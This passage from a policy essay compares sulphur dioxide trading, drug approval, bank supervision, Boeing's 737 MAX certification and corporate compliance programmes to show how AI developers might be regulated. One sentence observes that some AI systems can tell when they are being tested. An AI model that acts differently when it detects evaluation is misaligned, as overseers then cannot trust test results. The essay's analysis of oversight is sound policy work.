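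Emissions trading was an easier case than bank supervision or drug approval in one respect, because Congress was mainly adding a control. Many old plants had faced no comparable national limit before. Plants with allowances still had to meet the separate limits that protect local air quality.

Congress did replace one earlier safeguard, and the transfer was close to ideal. Under the old law, new coal plants had to remove a certain percentage of their sulphur dioxide, which in practice forced them to install scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. The 1990 law dropped this requirement but told the EPA to write new standards under which a new plant would emit no more than the old ones allowed. It also provided that the old requirement would return if a later Congress abolished new plants' duty to hold allowances.

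### What carries over to AI

The table scores each programme on the five conditions a later control must meet. The drug approval scores describe the system before the 2022 reform.

| Condition | SEC programme | Accelerated approval | Sulphur dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Failed: banks could leave at will | Held: the duty to run a trial stayed in force | Held: the duty was in statute, with a fallback for new plants |
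| Authority | Weak: supervision depended on the banks' consent | Held, but slow if a company objected | Held: penalties were fixed in advance |
| Capacity | Failed: about 20 staff and no completed inspections in 18 months | Partial: the FDA could judge a trial, but the company had to run it | Held: monitors recorded emissions every hour |
| Incentive | Weak: strict supervision might drive a bank away | Weak: companies kept selling during delays | Held: excess emissions cost far more than allowances |
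| Timing | Failed: approval came before inspections finished | Often failed: drugs were on sale for years without proof | Held: monitors came before the limits |

Some of the sulphur programme's features would be fairly easy to copy. A legislature could set a fixed daily fine for a late safety audit, so that a regulator wouldn't need to prove what harm the delay caused. A developer that has relaxed a model's refusals because a classifier checks the answers could also build its software to restore the stricter refusals whenever the classifier stops working. The 2022 drug reform suggests requiring a developer to have its monitoring running before it removes the older safeguard. Ideally, the developer would also have test results, since a trial still under way can fail.

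#### Measurability

A chimney monitor measures the pollutant itself, but no comparable instrument exists for most harm from AI. OpenAI can count the influence operations it has stopped but not those it missed. People also disagree about what counts as manipulation, while they agree on what counts as a ton of sulphur dioxide.

Regulators can measure some useful things, such as how quickly a company reviews complaints or what share of its traffic passes through a filter. They could also borrow the EPA's approach to missing data. If a developer claims that monitoring protects the public, a regulator could treat any use the developer can't see as unprotected until the developer shows otherwise. This would be harsh on developers whose customers, such as hospitals, have good reasons for privacy, but it would stop developers from benefiting when they can't see how their systems are used.

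A developer's own safety evaluations are more like the banks' risk models than like chimney monitors, because the company designs the test, runs it and has a financial interest in the result. The banks had long records of market prices and still badly underestimated their losses. Developers have much less experience with catastrophic misuse, and some of the systems they test can tell that they are being tested. Bear Stearns also shows that a firm can fully meet a poorly chosen numerical standard and still collapse.

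#### The number of companies and users

The EPA started emissions trading with a few hundred generating units, all too large to conceal, and it knew who owned each one and whom to bill. The FDA likewise deals with an identifiable company for each drug.

The most capable AI models also come from a few developers, so automatic penalties and compulsory monitoring could work reasonably well for them. They would work much less well further downstream, where a regulator often can't identify the companies and users involved. If the later control has to apply there, the success of the sulphur programme gives little reason to expect it to work.

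Supervision can fail even when a regulator has few companies to watch. The SEC supervised only five banks and still couldn't finish its inspections. It had roughly four people for each of these enormous groups, and it couldn't stop them from withdrawing from supervision. An AI regulator would need authority that doesn't depend on developers' consent and enough staff to understand each developer's systems.

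#### Reversibility

Emissions trading works because one plant's cut can balance another's excess. The damage from acid rain comes mainly from the total over a wide area, and a plant that emits too much one year can give up allowances the next. A few kinds of AI misuse are roughly like this. If a provider stops 95% of spam, people can live with the remaining 5%. But nobody would accept a thousand refusals elsewhere as an offset for one case in which a developer's model helped someone make a pathogen.

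Drug approval is a better comparison for a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can withdraw the model for everyone at once, as the FDA did with Makena and its generics, although this doesn't undo harm already done. Speed is a bigger difficulty, because developers often replace their best models within a year. A study that took 27.6 months would usually end when few people still used the model. A confirmatory test for AI would have to be much faster, or apply to a safeguard that the developer keeps from one model to the next.

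Downloaded models cannot be withdrawn. When Bear Stearns was collapsing, the Federal Reserve could still lend money over a weekend and limit the damage to the rest of the financial system. No authority has a comparable emergency power over copies of a model after its developer publishes the weights, so any test that might change the decision to publish must be done beforehand.

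## Corporate compliance programmes offered in place of outside enforcement

An authority that can't inspect everything may ask companies to inspect themselves. It visits less often, lets a manufacturer certify part of its own product, or sets aside a prosecution. In return, the company promises a compliance programme, a set of internal controls such as training, record-keeping and audits. This exchange can make sense for both sides, because the company's engineers know the product better than a visiting official does, and the authority can spend its limited budget on firms it considers riskier. But the company then decides how hard to look for problems it would have to pay to fix.

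AI developers' safety frameworks are a recent example of companies offering to regulate themselves in place of outside enforcement. Older examples in aviation, the chemical industry and employment law provide much better evidence of what companies do after making that promise.

### How Boeing helped to certify the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new airliner before US airlines can fly it, and for decades it has delegated some of this work to the manufacturer's engineers. It used to approve and supervise those engineers individually. A 2005 rule let it authorise a whole company instead. Boeing then chose and managed the employees who represented the FAA, and the FAA supervised Boeing's procedures rather than the engineers themselves.

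The fullest account of the results is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which its Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The staff found that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had a conflict of interest. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

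The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage showed the nose pointing too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on a reading from only one, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

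Boeing relied on pilots to deal with an MCAS fault and assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that they would react within about four seconds. But one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and considered the outcome catastrophic. Airline pilots had no reason to expect the fault, because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of their manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

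On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the tail, which saved the aircraft. The captain reported the warnings but didn't mention that step. The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft without the extra pilot. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died.

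Even then, the FAA kept relying on pilots. It issued an emergency directive that reminded them how to cut the power but didn't name MCAS. Its own analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew cut the power, but they couldn't raise the nose by hand and appear to have turned the power back on. All 157 people on board died.

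The pilots were a poor substitute for a second sensor because they had only seconds to act and lacked the information to understand the fault. Poor maintenance may have contributed, and the committee's staff discuss allegations against both airlines. But good maintenance only makes a sensor fault less likely, so Boeing still had to design for one.

Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's claim that Boeing had captured its regulator is open to argument. Its account of MCAS is harder to dismiss, because it draws on accident investigations and Boeing's records. The staff also note that both Boeing and the FAA suggested the certification had complied with FAA regulations. If it had, the MAX met its regulator's requirements and still crashed, much as Bear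 Stearns met the SEC's requirements until it collapsed.

### The prosecution that Boeing avoided

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. It said two Boeing pilots had misled FAA officials, who were deciding on training requirements, about when MCAS would operate. The Department agreed to defer prosecution for three years, and Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and to run a programme to prevent and detect fraud. There was no independent monitor, so prosecutors relied heavily on Boeing's own reports about its progress.

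On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the victims' families, argues in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the blowout exposed Boeing's failure to meet its safety obligations under the agreement. In May the Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce the anti-fraud programme it had promised. Boeing disagreed. Prosecutors might have reached the same conclusion without the accident, but they had not announced a breach in the previous three years.

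| Agreement | Guilty plea | Who would check the programme | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred prosecution, 2021 | No | Boeing, reporting to prosecutors | Department found a breach in May 2024 |
| Plea deal, 2024 | Yes | An independent monitor | Judge rejected the deal |
| Non-prosecution, 2025 | No | A consultant hired by Boeing | Judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 |

The judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal partly because of how the government would choose the monitor. The Department then dropped its demand for a guilty plea. According to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), the 2025 agreement includes a fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the victims' families (about $1.3 million for each person killed), and $455 million for Boeing's compliance, safety and quality programmes. O'Connor thought the agreement "fails to secure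 the necessary accountability" but said he had no authority to refuse to dismiss the case. A federal appeals court upheld his decision on 31 March 2026.

Prosecutors justified settling by arguing that a jury might have acquitted Boeing entirely, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), and a jury had already acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families supported the deal, as Yamat reported in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. Cassell's clients objected that the deal provided too little oversight of Boeing, according to eTurboNews' *Families of Boeing 737 MAX Crash Victims File Emergency Appeal*. Families can still seek damages, and Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes preparations for a third federal jury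 trial.

The 2021 agreement with Boeing comes close to policy laundering, because prosecutors put a criminal case on hold in return for a programme that nobody had shown would work. But they could still pursue the charge, an option that most people who rely on a promised control in AI don't have. Using that option was difficult because, even after Boeing had broken its promise, the government had to persuade a judge or a jury, and it eventually settled for another promise. About 40% of the money in the final deal is for Boeing's own programmes. The penalties for excess sulphur dioxide were more dependable because nobody had to decide whether to prosecute.

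### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

One company's failures can't show how often self-regulation works, but in the chemical industry, researchers could compare many companies that had made a promise with others that hadn't.

Public trust in the chemical industry fell sharply in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that was mandatory for its members. It included more than 100 management practices but set no levels for pollution. For example, members had to keep reducing waste, but could comply by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress each year, nobody outside had to verify it, and the association had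 expelled no one for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme with data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. US law required these facilities to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted these releases by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

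Companies with high emissions for their line of business were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. That alone doesn't count against the programme, since an effort to clean up an industry should attract firms that need cleaning up. But members then did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that membership did harm, because the gap was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between firms.

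The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox's firm-level estimates imply that after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members. One explanation they offer is that Responsible Care shifted public attention to the companies outside it. Membership may have been a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless firms look alike.

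Members in the study may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies did, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The study also didn't cover accidents, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran later found considerably fewer of those at members' plants than at comparable ones. Responsible Care may therefore have helped prevent explosions and spills, which are expensive for the company itself, while doing little about routine pollution, which mostly harms other people.

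The association later made Responsible Care stricter. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). According to a federal report King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. Because the law already required every plant to publish its emissions, outsiders could show that the original promise was weak. Few AI companies have to publish anything comparable about misuse of their models.

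### When companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked which companies keep their promises to self-regulate. They studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency had offered to reduce penalties for companies that looked for their own violations, reported them promptly and fixed them. Short and Toffel treated joining this scheme as a promise to self-regulate and examined whether a facility's compliance improved afterwards.

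Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. In the usual exchange, an authority rewards a compliance programme with fewer inspections. If inspections are part of what makes the programme work, this reward weakens the programme.

Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had joined without an explicit threat of sanctions. A company that volunteers is more likely to have managers who care about the result, whereas one trying to avoid a penalty may do only what that requires. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

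Boeing's 2021 programme had several of these disadvantages. The company accepted it to avoid prosecution, had just admitted misleading a regulator, and had no independent monitor. One case can't confirm a statistical pattern, but an official who knew of these findings should have expected problems with the programme.

Customers can sometimes monitor a company's compliance. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China certified to international management standards. The certificates looked alike, but how far the companies complied depended on their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them, and the sanctions the companies expected. As with the travel agency and its chatbot, customer pressure helps only when customers want the product to be safe.

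### Cosmetic compliance

A compliance programme can protect a company legally even if it changes little inside the company. The sociologist Lauren Edelman traced how this happened in American employment law. The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but left employers unsure what they had to do. Personnel managers and lawyers responded with written policies, training and complaint procedures, and most large employers eventually adopted them. Judges then began to accept the existence of these measures as evidence of fair treatment.

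*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined more than a thousand federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' formal compliance structures without asking whether they worked. For example, an employer might win a harassment case partly because the woman suing hadn't used its complaint procedure, even if she avoided it because the manager who handled complaints was a friend of the man who harassed her. In such a case, the court rewards the employer for having a formal procedure, even though it is decoupled from practice.

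The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec extended the criticism to corporate law generally in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). American law often reduces a company's liability if it has an effective compliance programme, but Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes prevent misconduct. Codes of conduct, training courses and hotlines are easy to copy, and courts have difficulty distinguishing a programme that works from one that only appears to. She also argued that the lawyers and consultants who sell compliance have an interest in exaggerating the legal danger and the value of their remedy. As a result, the law can deter too little misconduct while companies waste a lot of money on compliance.

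Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, an effective compliance programme can cut a company's fine by 60%. The fine is a base amount multiplied by a figure from a range that depends on the company's culpability score. At the standard score of five, the range is one to two. An effective programme takes three points off the score, which lowers the range to 0.4 to 0.8. If the base amount is $10 million, the minimum fine falls from $10 million to $4 million. A company with a 20% chance of conviction would therefore expect to save at least $1.2 million, so a $1 million programme would pay for itself even if it prevented no offences, provided that the court accepted it as effective.

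Supporters of internal controls have a good answer to some of the criticism. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer compare three ways to regulate a company. A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter; set a result, such as a maximum amount of pollution; or require the company to study its own risks, plan how to control them and keep records. They argue that the third way is best when companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all and the regulator can't easily measure results.

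Food safety is one of their examples. An inspector can't test every sausage for bacteria, and a rule written for a sausage factory won't suit a fish cannery. Regulators therefore require each factory to write a plan that identifies the points where contamination could occur and sets a limit for each (such as a cooking temperature). The factory must also record whether it stays within those limits. It has the information needed to write the plan, and an inspector can check the plan and the records.

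AI fits this description quite well. Developers' models and customers vary a great deal, and nobody can reliably measure how much harm a model will do. Requiring developers to write safety frameworks is therefore reasonable, and probably better than having a legislature prescribe a particular filter. But in Coglianese and Lazer's account, the government still has to judge whether the plans are adequate and whether companies follow them, especially when safety costs a company more than the company gains from it. Krawiec's criticism applies most strongly when an authority checks only that a programme exists.

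### Inspectors, penalties and reporting lines

The nuclear power industry shows that companies can police each other under the right conditions. After the Three Mile Island accident, US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who considered it highly successful. Like Responsible Care, the institute belonged to the industry, but it was backed by a powerful regulator. It twice shared its assessments with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. There were also fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and they faced less competition, so a similar institute for AI might be harder to sustain.

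King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose sanctions. These people must be both informed and independent of the company. A newspaper may know little about a company's safety tests, while the company's engineers know a lot but depend on it for their jobs. The auditors promised in the White House accord may become well informed, but nobody has the legal power to act on what they find. California can impose fines but may not learn of a violation unless someone reports it.

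A penalty also has to be large enough to deter violations. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations that included interfering with the independence of safety officials. Boeing's annual revenue is more than $60 billion, and a delayed delivery could easily cost it more than the fine.

That interference occurred after Congress had tried to prevent it. A December 2020 law gave the FAA a role in approving the individual company employees who represent the agency, and prohibited companies from putting undue pressure on them. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee still pressed one of these representatives to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the representative had found that it didn't meet the standards. The law did give the FAA clear grounds to penalise this pressure.

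Safety staff at an AI developer are in much the same position when they evaluate a model their employer wants to release. Their findings usually go to the executives who decide on the release and also answer for revenue. A company can make these staff more independent by having them report to its board, or by giving a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to call in reviewers. Neither arrangement is as strong as the nuclear one, in which an inspector's bad report could reach an authority that could shut the plant.
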